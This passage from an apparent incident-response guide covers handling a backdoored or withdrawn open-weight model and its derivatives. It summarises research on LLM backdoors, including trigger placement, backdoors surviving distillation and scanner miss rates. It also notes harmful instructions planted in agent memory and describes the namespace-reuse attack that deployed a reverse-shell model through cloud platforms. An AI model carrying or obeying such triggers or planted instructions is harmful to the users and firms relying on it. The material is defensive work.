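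None of these methods would let the firm certify a cleaned model. They can reduce the risk from a model the firm has already decided to keep for a while, but they lower its quality somewhat, and the firm has to test it again.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each test, and $n$ independent tests produce no failure. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

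$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the firm can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but only for inputs like those it tested. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests, the chance that any of 3,000 tests drawn from those requests contains it is about 0.3 percent. The tests would almost always come out clean even if the backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, and the failure rate for those requests would be close to 100 percent.

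If the firm knows the trigger, the same formula becomes useful. If 300 triggered prompts produce no failures, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, provided the tests use the trigger as an attacker would. In Sumit and colleagues' tests, Gemma students that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt responded to it at least 85 percent of the time there, but only 10 to 14 percent of the time in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position made little difference in its models, and that words other than the planted trigger also worked. The firm can't know in advance which kind of model it has, so it should test the trigger in several positions, along with parts and variations of it. It should also run the same tests on an unrelated model to learn how often the behavior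 occurs without a backdoor.

The bound also applies to the scanners. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 21 percent, by the exact version of the formula. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 20 responses without the trigger, all from one model, so even a result with no false alarms couldn't rule out a rate of 14 percent.

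A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor, but often not by enough. Suppose the firm thinks a report of a backdoor is 50 percent likely to be true. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, so if the firm were sure that any backdoor was of that kind, a clean scan would lower the probability to about 11 percent. If half of the plausible backdoors were of kinds the scanner can't detect, the probability would fall only to about 36 percent. The 50 percent and the half are invented for illustration, but the second case seems closer to an adopter's real situation.

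### Discard or keep

The argument for always discarding derivatives is that no available method can show that a backdoor is gone. An attacker who planned for fine-tuning or distillation may have chosen a backdoor that survives it, and the adopter can't know how capable the attacker was. A known trigger may not be the only one, since one of the attacks De Muri and colleagues tested plants several, each of which works alone. The ToxScreen team's *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes the stronger claim that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't defend against a well-made backdoor. Models have many harmless triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and a defender searching without a target would find those too.

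This position requires good evidence about the upstream model and the derivative's lineage, but none about the derivative itself. A trigger that other researchers have reproduced would be enough, but an unexplained takedown or a single scanner flag would not.

The argument for keeping some models is that the risk depends on how they are used. Simple backdoors often fade in models built on the original, especially distilled ones, and rebuilding takes time and money. The replacement may be another download that nobody has tested as thoroughly, but a model from a known attacker is much more likely to have a second backdoor than one from a maker with no such history.

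Anyone who wants to keep a derivative should have evidence of four things:

- The trigger and the behavior, from a published analysis or a scan that recovered a working trigger.
- Clean results for that trigger and its variations, on the exact files in use.
- A use in which the worst plausible answer would do little harm, with a person reading each answer and no tools attached.
- Control over the input, so that outsiders can't easily send the model text.

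Limits on what the model reads and where its answers go matter most, because they still help if the tests missed something. If a model reads text from strangers and its answers reach customers or other programs, the firm should discard it once the backdoor is confirmed, whatever the tests show. For an internal tool that drafts notes, keeping a tested model for a few months is reasonable. The firm should set an end date and reopen the decision if anyone reports a second trigger.

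| Model | If the trigger is unknown | If the trigger is known and the tests are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune A, support replies | Discard, since customers can type anything | Discard |
| Fine-tune B, contract summaries | Discard, since outsiders write the contracts | Keep briefly, for summaries that someone checks against the contract |
| Fine-tune C, code-review adapter | Stop using it, since it runs only on the upstream model | Same |
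| Merge | Discard | Discard |
| Four-bit GGUF files | Discard with the upstream model | Same |
| Distilled laptop model | Keep briefly for the firm's own documents, with a person reading the output | Keep for the same use, once a search of its training data finds no trigger |

"Discard" here means taking a model out of use and moving it to quarantine, along with its intermediate checkpoints. The firm shouldn't delete the evidence copies yet, because if a researcher publishes the trigger in November, it will want to test the trigger on fine-tune A to find out what customers could have received since the spring.

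## Rolling back and rebuilding on a clean base

The hypothetical firm can probably go back to the weights it downloaded in March if the July payload is the only fault. But if the upstream model has a backdoor and nobody knows the trigger, the firm has very little left that it can safely run.

### Three ways to recover

The firm can return to an earlier version, repeat its fine-tuning on a clean base (a model with no link to the compromised one), or switch to a different model and do without the fine-tuning.

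| Choice | What the firm must have kept | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | The old files, their digests stored out of the payload's reach, and the matching prompts and settings | The fault began after that version |
| Repeat the fine-tune | Training data, training settings, prompt format, test set | The data doesn't come from the bad model |
| Replace the model | Prompts, tool definitions, test set | A general model does the job well enough |

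All three need a test set to check whether the new model is as good as the old one. The labels should come from people. If the compromised model supplied them, a replacement would score higher by agreeing with that model.

If the compromise was a payload, the firm could resume training from any of its nine earlier checkpoints whose digests still match those it recorded earlier, but if it was a backdoor, all nine are suspect.

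The training data may be the most valuable thing to have kept. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that tag films the way a particular user would. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points on one base-model upgrade and 12.1 on another when the new model had only a general-purpose adapter. Retraining on each user's own labels brought accuracy slightly above its original level. The test covered only 19 users and one narrow task, but a firm that fine-tuned a model on its own support replies should expect a similar loss if it can't repeat the training.

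The firm should also store its own copy of the clean base. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* shows that the company's training service retired Llama 3.1 8B in June 2026. After that, even a customer with perfect records of how they fine-tuned that model could no longer repeat the process there.

### Why an earlier revision may not be clean

The March revision is probably fine if somebody stole the maker's password in July and used it to add the hostile code. If the maker added the code, the March scripts are still harmless, but the weights may contain a backdoor because they came from the same person. The first Malspark files also had clean templates but already contained the trojan.

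The firm should ask the maker and the hub what happened, and check whether the July commit came from a new contributor or coincided with changes to the maker's other models. If neither gives a credible explanation within a few days, the firm would be safer treating every revision from that publisher as suspect and rebuilding on another publisher's model.

A familiar account name doesn't prove that a model is genuine, since a stranger may have taken over the name. Hugging Face normally redirects a renamed account's old address to the new one, but Unit 42 found that the redirect stops once someone else registers the old name. The firm should therefore request the old version by commit hash and compare digests.

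### Why an adapter can't simply move to another base

Fine-tune C is an adapter, and it may not work properly if attached to a clean base. A layer with an adapter computes $Wx + BAx$, where $x$ is the input from the earlier layers. Training fits $B$ and $A$ to the values of $x$ that one particular base produces.

The adapter's matrices may not fit a different base at all. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 attention layers. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, and 18 of them use another kind of attention that lacks some of the matrices the adapter modifies. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, and the tokens are numbered differently. Loading the old adapter on the new model fails with an error, so the engineer can at least see that something is wrong.

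An adapter trained on one base model will load on another without an error if the shapes match, but it works badly. Chen and colleagues copied personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the model changed 23 percent of the answers it had previously got right. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, found the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B after further training of the base. The old adapter did worse on every updated base than on the original, though still better than no adapter.

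Several research groups have tried to avoid the retraining:

- *Cross-LoRA* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), which is about image generators, translate the old adapter's weights to fit the new base without any training data.
- Xu and colleagues blend the old adapter with the difference between the two bases, then train from there. On one task this reached the target accuracy in 8 hours, against 71 for an adapter trained from scratch.
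- Chen and colleagues use the old model as a teacher for a new adapter. On film tagging, the result came within 1.7 points of retraining on the labels.

These methods are for routine upgrades and assume that the old model can be trusted, which is no longer true after a backdoor. The second method starts from a calculation that includes the compromised weights. The third distills from the compromised model, which can pass on a backdoor if the training prompts contain the trigger. Any resulting model is another derivative, and the firm would have to test it like the ones it has just discarded. That may be worth doing if the training labels are gone, but otherwise retraining is simpler.

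Full fine-tunes can sometimes move between closely related models. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and added the difference to a newer base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{new base}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{old base}})$$

Moving the instruction training of Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B this way raised the newer model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.6 to 79.8 percent. The official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scores 86.5 percent. The result depends heavily on how close the two models are. In tests on successive checkpoints of another model, a difference taken from a nearby checkpoint raised the last checkpoint's score from 65.5 to 77.1 percent, while one from a very early checkpoint cut it to 19.6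 percent.

The formula is interesting for an adopter because it subtracts the upstream model. If that model was a light fine-tune of a public base, the firm could take fine-tune A, subtract the upstream weights and add the difference to the public base. In principle, most of the backdoor would cancel out. But Lin and colleagues didn't test this with a backdoored model, and training on top of a backdoor may have changed it in ways the subtraction doesn't remove. The firm could use the result as a stopgap, with the same limits as any derivative it keeps.

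### What the bad model produced

The firm also has to deal with six months of the model's output. If the fault was a payload and the weights are intact, the outputs are probably no worse for it, and recording the dates is enough. If the model had a backdoor, the work needed on each output depends on what that output still affects.

| Output | What to do |
|---|---|
| Synthetic training data and labels | Regenerate with a clean model, or have people relabel |
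| Embeddings in a search index | Regenerate the whole index |
| Code the model wrote or approved | Review, starting with code in production |
| Agent memory | Copy as evidence, then reset |
| Decisions | Review those that somebody can still reverse, record the others |
| Chat answers and drafts | Record, and search them if the trigger becomes known |

Training data comes first because it can spread the fault to new models. This includes the 40,000 contract summaries, as well as any chatbot replies added to fine-tune A's training set.

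Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that a search can find similar ones. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so an index that mixes old and new ones returns poor results, even if the old ones are harmless. The firm therefore can't replace them gradually. If a separate, unaffected model produced the embeddings, the firm can keep the index, except for any documents that the compromised model wrote.

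Fine-tune C reviewed code and, if backdoored, could have approved a flaw. Engineers should look again at changes that no person reviewed, especially in login and payment code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code, so engineers should also check what any agent executed.

Responders can easily overlook an agent's memory, which usually consists of plain-text notes that a clean replacement model will also read. If the compromised model saved a harmful instruction there, the new one might follow it. CoSAI recommends resetting memory and purging conversation history during containment, and the firm should confirm that someone did so before connecting a new model to the same memory store.

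All of this depends on logs that record which model produced each output. CoSAI's list of what to log for every request includes the model's name and version, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and a session number that links the entries. The firm should also log the model's digest, because a name like "support-bot" may point to the March revision in July and the August revision a month later. It also needs the raw text of each answer. A model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so rerunning an old prompt doesn't show what the customer received.

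With such logs, the firm can list every output of a quarantined model in one query. Otherwise, it has to go by deployment dates and treat everything from that period as suspect. At 2,000 answers a day, the chatbot would have produced over 360,000 since March. That is too many to read, so until the trigger is known, reviewers should start with the outputs that led to a payment, a contract or a change in access rights.

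### What the rebuild costs

The total is a sum over the derivatives $d$ that the firm wants back:

$$C = \sum_d \left(c_d + p_d + e_d + h_d w_d\right)$$

Here $c_d$ is computing, $p_d$ is data preparation, $e_d$ is evaluation, $h_d$ is the number of working hours without the model, and $w_d$ is the cost of each of those hours.

Training services charge per million tokens. Thinking Machines charges $0.44 to train an adapter on Qwen3-8B. Costbench's comparison page *Lamini vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* lists $0.54 for full fine-tuning with Together AI and puts data preparation at $3,000 to $8,000 of labor. Together AI also bills for validation tokens. If the customer turns off packing, which combines short examples, it bills every example at the maximum length, which could multiply the price of training on short support replies.

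Suppose the firm chooses Qwen3-8B as its clean base, still has its training data, and needs three training runs per model because the old settings don't suit the new base. Downtime is two working weeks, or 80 hours. The $300 an hour for fine-tune A is the chatbot's overtime figure from the shutdown decision. The other hourly costs, the token counts and the evaluation costs below are invented.

| Derivative | MTok per run | Computing | Data | Evaluation | Downtime | Total |
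|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune A | 120 | $190 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $24,000 | $30,190 |
| Fine-tune B | 165 | $270 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $10,270 |
| Fine-tune C | 120 | $160 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $6,660 |
| Merge | none | $0 | $0 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Laptop model | 440 | $760 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $0 | $3,260 |
| All five | | $1,380 | $10,000 | $10,500 | $30,000 | $51,880 |

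The laptop model's computing cost includes about $50 for the new fine-tune B to write the 40,000 summaries again, at Thinking Machines' rates for running Qwen3-8B. The laptop model has no downtime because the old version stays in limited use. The firm can't rebuild the merge by itself because the other company's half also came from the bad model. The $1,500 is for testing whether the new fine-tune A can do the merge's job alone.

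Computing is less than 3 percent of the total. Rental prices for processors also suggest that its share is small. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82 an hour for Nvidia's H100, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group that includes cheaper chips. Xu and colleagues cite about four hours on one A100 for a typical adapter, or roughly $10. Their slow case, the 71-hour run, involved 393,000 training examples. It would cost between $900 and $1,600 even if it used all eight processors in their server the whole time.

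A mid-sized firm therefore gains little from methods that save training time, unless they also shorten the outage. Two more weeks of downtime would add $30,000. Losing the training data for the three fine-tunes would add up to $15,000, according to Costbench's range, and probably some of that downtime too. It makes sense to rebuild fine-tune A first, and fine-tune B has to be rebuilt before the laptop model that learns from it.

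The table leaves out the staff assistant, which runs on the upstream model itself and needs a replacement. At $500 an hour, each working day without it costs another $4,000.

### Few public cases

No organization appears to have published an account of retraining or rolling back its models because an upstream model turned out to be malicious. Some have probably done it quietly. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts who ranked better sharing of incident information second among their priorities for AI security, which fits with how little is public.

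The closest evidence on rebuilding after a compromise comes from routine upgrades. Apple changed the model on its phones at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, and each adapter works with only one version of the model. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on a single day in June. Developers evidently rebuild fine-tunes on new bases as ordinary work, but they get notice and can use the old model for comparison while they rebuild.

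The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more pessimistic. Its joint report on Chinese open-weight models compares them to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison seems too pessimistic for a firm that knows where its models are, because files are easier to replace than equipment on towers. But the report also found that much use of these models is hard to track, and an organization that can't track its own use may need years to remove them.

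### Checks before the models return

CoSAI advises restoring service in phases, with criteria agreed in advance and approval from leadership at the main steps. For the firm, each rebuilt model should pass these checks:

1. Every input has a known origin: the base's digest, the training data, the settings and the scripts. Nothing in the list comes from a quarantined model.
2. The server loads a pinned revision that the firm has signed, with the remote-code option off, or with scripts that an engineer has read.
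3. The model meets the agreed scores on the test set, in the exact format and precision that customers will use.
4. Testers try to reproduce the original attack. If the trigger is known, they use it and its variations.
5. The engineers practice switching back to the fallback model, and time it.
6. The product's owner and the incident commander both approve the return.

Besides the average score used in the third check, Chen and colleagues measure negative flips, the share of questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. A customer who relied on one of those answers will notice the change even if the average has improved. The firm should read the flips one by one where it can, because some may involve a product or a type of contract that the new training data covers poorly.

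After that, the chatbot could start with a quarter of its traffic, which at 2,000 questions a day produces 3,000 answers in six days. Staff should read these first 3,000 answers, which is enough to catch most faults that affect one answer in a thousand and takes about 25 hours at 30 seconds each. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably still go unnoticed, so choosing a clean base matters more than any amount of monitoring afterward.

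The staff assistant should come back with document search only, then regain its three internal tools one at a time. CoSAI calls for closer monitoring during recovery, with extra logging and scheduled reviews, but doesn't say for how long. A month seems reasonable for the chatbot, which receives most kinds of question within days. Contract summaries need at least a full quarter, because some contracts arrive only at quarter's end. During this period, an alert should go off whenever a log entry contains the digest of a quarantined model, since that means a copy is still running somewhere.

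## When a model is withdrawn without proof of malice

Suppose instead that the loader scripts are clean in every revision, nobody has described a trigger, and the September message meant only that the repository had disappeared. The hypothetical firm has no hosts to rebuild, no keys to replace and no security reason to discard its fine-tunes. It still has to find out why the model disappeared, and it still needs its list of copies and derivatives, because its lawyers can't check the rights to a model they don't know about.

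| Reason | What the adopter may usually still do | What is legally unsettled | Steps that fall away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or disputed training data | Run the model while the dispute continues, but remove illegal material from datasets at once | Whether weights count as a copy of the data | Host cleaning, new credentials, trigger tests |
| License change | Keep using the old version if its license can't be revoked | Whether the terms reach distilled models | The same, and the shutdown |
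| Publisher's safety concern | Keep using it, except where the reported fault matters | How far a warning increases the adopter's liability | Host cleaning, new credentials |
| Government restriction | Keep using it outside the restricted uses | How much modification changes a model's origin | Host cleaning, new credentials, trigger tests |
| No explanation | Continue low-risk uses until a set date | Possibly any of the above | None permanently, until the reason is known |

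### LAION-5B and its cleaned reissue

The best-documented withdrawal is of a dataset, LAION-5B. The German nonprofit LAION published it as a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the linked images. LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, calling this temporary. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that the abuse data must be deleted immediately under Article 17 of the EU's data protection law.

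The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. The team removed the links without opening them (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organizations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. The team compared these with hashes it had computed for the whole dataset in early 2023, and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as live. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it covers only material those organizations knew about by July 2024. To reduce the remaining risk, the team also removed about 65 million entries that had suspicious captions and that an image filter rated almost certainly unsafe.

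People who still had the old list could clean it by deleting every entry missing from the new one. Most of the tens of millions of deleted entries are harmless, so comparing the two lists doesn't reveal which links were illegal. The same method works for any dataset selected from LAION-5B. It doesn't work for a model trained on the linked images, because the weights have no separate entry for each image.

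An adopter that downloaded the images themselves has a more urgent problem, because possessing such material is a crime in the US and many other countries. Preserving a copy as evidence, the usual advice, could then be harmful. The adopter should block access, leave the images unopened and call a lawyer before anyone copies anything.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel also wanted the models withdrawn. Fortune (2023) quotes a proposal that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions" of the older Stable Diffusion for download. An article archived by the AI Incident Database says the Stanford report made a narrower demand, to withdraw models built on version 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards.

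Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Its publisher, Runway, removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) suggests that its researchers' own questions prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them it hadn't taken the model down, and Runway didn't answer. Both explanations were plausible, but an adopter couldn't confirm either.

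The removal had little effect on existing copies. IEEE Spectrum reports that the model was downloaded from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before its removal, and found it still available on Civitai, another distributor, along with hundreds of derivatives. Within about a week, someone had re-uploaded it to Hugging Face under a new account. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page lists the re-upload with 2.36 million downloads.

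Deleting the repository didn't end anyone's license either, because the model was released under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, whose copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. Under the same license, users are supposed to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but the publisher no longer offers any version.

A model's license is valid only if the publisher had the right to grant it. In an earlier discussion, *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff responded to a takedown request by marking the repository as having "potential/disputed IP rights" between Runway and Stability AI, and said they might disable it. Stability AI had paid for the computing. An adopter who saw the notice in time could have saved the files and asked both companies who owned the model.

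### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models or algorithms as well as the improperly obtained data behind them.

| Company and year | The data | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles collected by deception | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Faces in users' photos, used without proper consent | Face-recognition models, within 90 days |
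| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without parental consent | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images from face recognition in shops | The images, and algorithms developed from them |

The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data. Read literally, that phrase includes fine-tunes of such models, and probably merges. But an FTC order binds the company it names, not someone who downloaded the model earlier. The Rite Aid order went somewhat further by also requiring the company to tell third parties to delete what they had received or built. None of the four orders dealt with weights that anyone could download, so it is unclear how the FTC would handle thousands of existing copies.

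European data protection law may put more responsibility on the adopter. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board expected a company deploying someone else's model that still contains personal data to assess whether the maker had processed that data lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the maker's breach doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

Copyright law is just as unsettled. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights weren't an infringing copy of its training images, because the model doesn't store those images. The same month, a court in Munich ruled that a language model that had memorized song lyrics contained copies of them. An adopter that operates in both countries could have the right to use a model in only one of them.

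### License changes and safety warnings

A new license usually covers only new versions. Apache 2.0, a common choice for open-weight models, grants copyright permission irrevocably, so an adopter who complies with it can keep the version it has. Meta's stricter license for Llama 3.1 lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and that user must then delete the model. The firm should look for the license file in its March copy, since the hub's page may now show different terms or none.

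Derivatives need a separate license check. A merged model has to satisfy the license of every parent. Some licenses set conditions on using a model's outputs to train other models, which could affect the firm's distilled laptop model. Nobody can be sure how courts would enforce such a term against a company that received only the outputs.

If the publisher withdrew the model because it gives dangerous answers, the license normally continues too. But the firm now knows about the fault, so a customer harmed by it later would find negligence easier to prove. The firm should test its fine-tunes for the reported fault and, if it finds it, turn off the affected use. Other uses may be able to continue, since a model that gives poor medical advice may still be adequate for sorting invoices.

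### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

Governments can also restrict models that their makers still offer. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, and expanded in July to include the delivery company DoorDash. The report draws on company documents, briefings from companies, classified briefings, and talks with agencies and researchers.

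| Company | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| Anysphere | Its flagship model, Composer 2, is built on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this from an independent developer |
| DoorDash | It had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run |

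These details come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 pages and found no allegation there that any of the companies had broken the law. It also reports that, according to the chairmen, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on the leading hub.

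The companies had ordinary commercial reasons for using these models. ComplexDiscovery reports that DoorDash's code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to an Anthropic model. In DoorDash's tests, the pair outperformed the two Anthropic models the company had used before, at lower cost. In a letter to DoorDash, reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accepted that firms may choose Chinese models for their capability, price and customizability, and concluded that no American open-weight model yet matched that combination.

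*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the warning that removal would take several years. That warning rests mostly on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE equipment. For models, the chairmen wrote in the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated up to six months for one model embedded in a larger system and almost no time for most of its other uses. Years are more plausible for a whole economy, because companies rename models and build them into products without naming the source, as with Composer 2.

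The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including:

- an American program to develop open-weight models
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process
- a ban in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

Adopters have no duty to follow these proposals unless they become law. Zhipu, one of the Chinese makers, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts what others may export to the company and doesn't in itself forbid anyone to run a model the company has published. Industry is already objecting to the proposals. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits from open-weight models across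 industries, including lower costs.

If a ban did pass, adopters would have trouble determining which models count as Chinese. Composer 2 is an American product on a Chinese base, and a model distilled from Qwen might contain no Chinese weights. Enforcement would also have to focus on users and hosting companies, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). China could also restrict access. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered doing so for foreign users of its most advanced models, which would cut adopters off from new versions but leave them with the ones they have.

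### Suspicion about origin and evidence of compromise

Much of the chairmen's evidence concerns harms other than a compromised copy of a model. They cite breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those breaches show what an attacker can do with the model, not whether a DeepSeek model that a bank runs for itself is compromised. Their evidence that somebody could strip the safeguards from a Zhipu model for about $4,400 also concerns misuse. They also allege that American models were copied through fraudulent accounts, which may create a legal dispute but doesn't put a backdoor in the weights.

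One finding is closer to a compromise. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An adopter can test its own model for this by running the same coding requests with and without such a mention and counting the insecure answers. If the two rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, then for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

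$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

requests. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent (invented rates), the firm would need about 290 of each kind. If the effect is there, the firm should respond as it would to a behavioral backdoor, whether or not anyone intended it.

The case for caution about a model's origin doesn't depend on proof of malice. A government with power over a developer could demand a hidden trigger, and tests are unlikely to find a rare one. That risk is a sensible reason to choose another base model for a power plant's control room or for work on military contracts, but it doesn't justify wiping servers and replacing passwords, because nothing has happened to them. The firm can switch models on its normal schedule. Running the current model on its own servers already greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees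 accepted.

### Missing repositories and abandoned names

When a model is withdrawn for any reason, software that fetches it by name stops working. A server that already has the files may carry on, so the failure often first appears when somebody adds a server or rebuilds a container. The error message gives little information about the cause. After Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository, the user aki0327 mistook the error for a licensing problem and asked for access in the thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user replied that the repository was gone and suggested a re-upload "with the same content". Add-ons that need the withdrawn model also break. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, a thread about one such add-on, muhammad-mujtaba-ai could only advise others to use something else.

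Adopters should not accept a re-upload because of its name alone. One mirror's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* at least states that the account is not connected to Runway. An adopter that recorded the digests of the original files can check whether a mirror has the same weights, and one that kept the files doesn't need a mirror.

An attacker can also exploit a missing repository if its owner deleted the whole account, because anyone can then register the account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) tested this attack on real platforms in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a Unit 42 study. They found several models that Google's Vertex AI offered for direct deployment from Hugging Face even though the owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under the old model's name, and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access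 to the container that served the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the Azure endpoint's permissions.

Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub and found thousands of repositories, including some well-known projects, that refer to models whose names an attacker could claim. Kaggle, which Google owns, also offered such models. Their own attacks were demonstrations, and they removed the payloads afterward. They describe no case in which a criminal had carried out such an attack.

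The danger is easier to miss when a model has moved to a new owner:

| | Account deleted | Model transferred, then old account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| What the hub returns | Error 404 | Redirect 307 to the new owner |
| What users notice | The model stops loading | Nothing |
| After an attacker registers the name | Loading works again, with the attacker's files | The attacker's files replace the redirect |

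In the first case, an outage that ends without explanation is a warning sign, but in the second, nobody has a reason to look. The firm could check every model name in its code each day and have someone investigate any 404 or 307 response.

After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained. They recommend pinning a commit, keeping a copy in trusted storage, and searching code for model names, including in default settings and comments. Pinning works because the attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit, so the download should fail instead of fetching the wrong files.

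### What the firm does about an unexplained removal

The firm asks the maker and the hub for the reason and schedules a review of the answer in 30 days. Meanwhile, it saves the March revision and its license file in its own registry and marks the model as yanked. Engineers change the code to load from the registry and block the old name at the proxy. Without the block, even if the September withdrawal was harmless, someone could reuse the name in December to deliver malicious code that runs when the model loads.

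The firm can also consider rebuilding on a clean base before anyone forces it to. The earlier estimate for all five derivatives was $51,880, of which $30,000 was downtime. If the old models keep running during the work, the cost is $21,880. If the firm waits and has a probability $p$ of suddenly losing the right to use the model, its expected cost is $51{,}880\,p$. Rebuilding early is cheaper on average only if

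$$p > \frac{21{,}880}{51{,}880} \approx 0.42$$

The firm is probably far less likely to lose a model that is under an irrevocable license and whose maker has merely lost interest. If the firm expects enough notice to rebuild without an outage, waiting is cheaper unless it is certain to lose the model. Either way, it should keep its training data and test set ready, and reopen the security investigation if the maker's eventual explanation mentions a stolen account.

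## Notifying users, regulators and the model's source

If the model has only disappeared from the hub, the hypothetical firm rarely has to tell anyone outside, unless a contract promises customers notice of such changes. The firm has more reason to notify others if the model contains a load-time payload or a behavioral backdoor, because a thief may now hold keys that customers gave the firm, and other organizations may be unknowingly running the same files.

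Under CoSAI's role matrix, legal staff are accountable for outside messages, and communications staff write them in consultation with the incident commander. CoSAI also recommends setting time limits in advance for disclosing a compromise in the model supply chain. These limits are worth setting because, early in an incident, lawyers will probably want to wait when engineers want to warn people.

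### Who needs to know

| Recipient | What they need most | When to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Which models to stop using, which credentials are about to stop working | Within the hour |
| Customers of the two products | Whether their data or keys were within reach, what to replace | As soon as they can do something about it |
| People who downloaded the firm's derivatives | The derivative's commit and digests, and the upstream revision behind it | The same day |
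| The hub | Repository, commit, file path, digest and the hostile lines | The same day, in private |
| The original publisher | The same, with a question about how the code got there | After the hub |
| Information-sharing bodies | Traces that others can search for | Once an engineer has confirmed them |
| Regulators | Whatever their form requires | By the legal deadline, even if incomplete |

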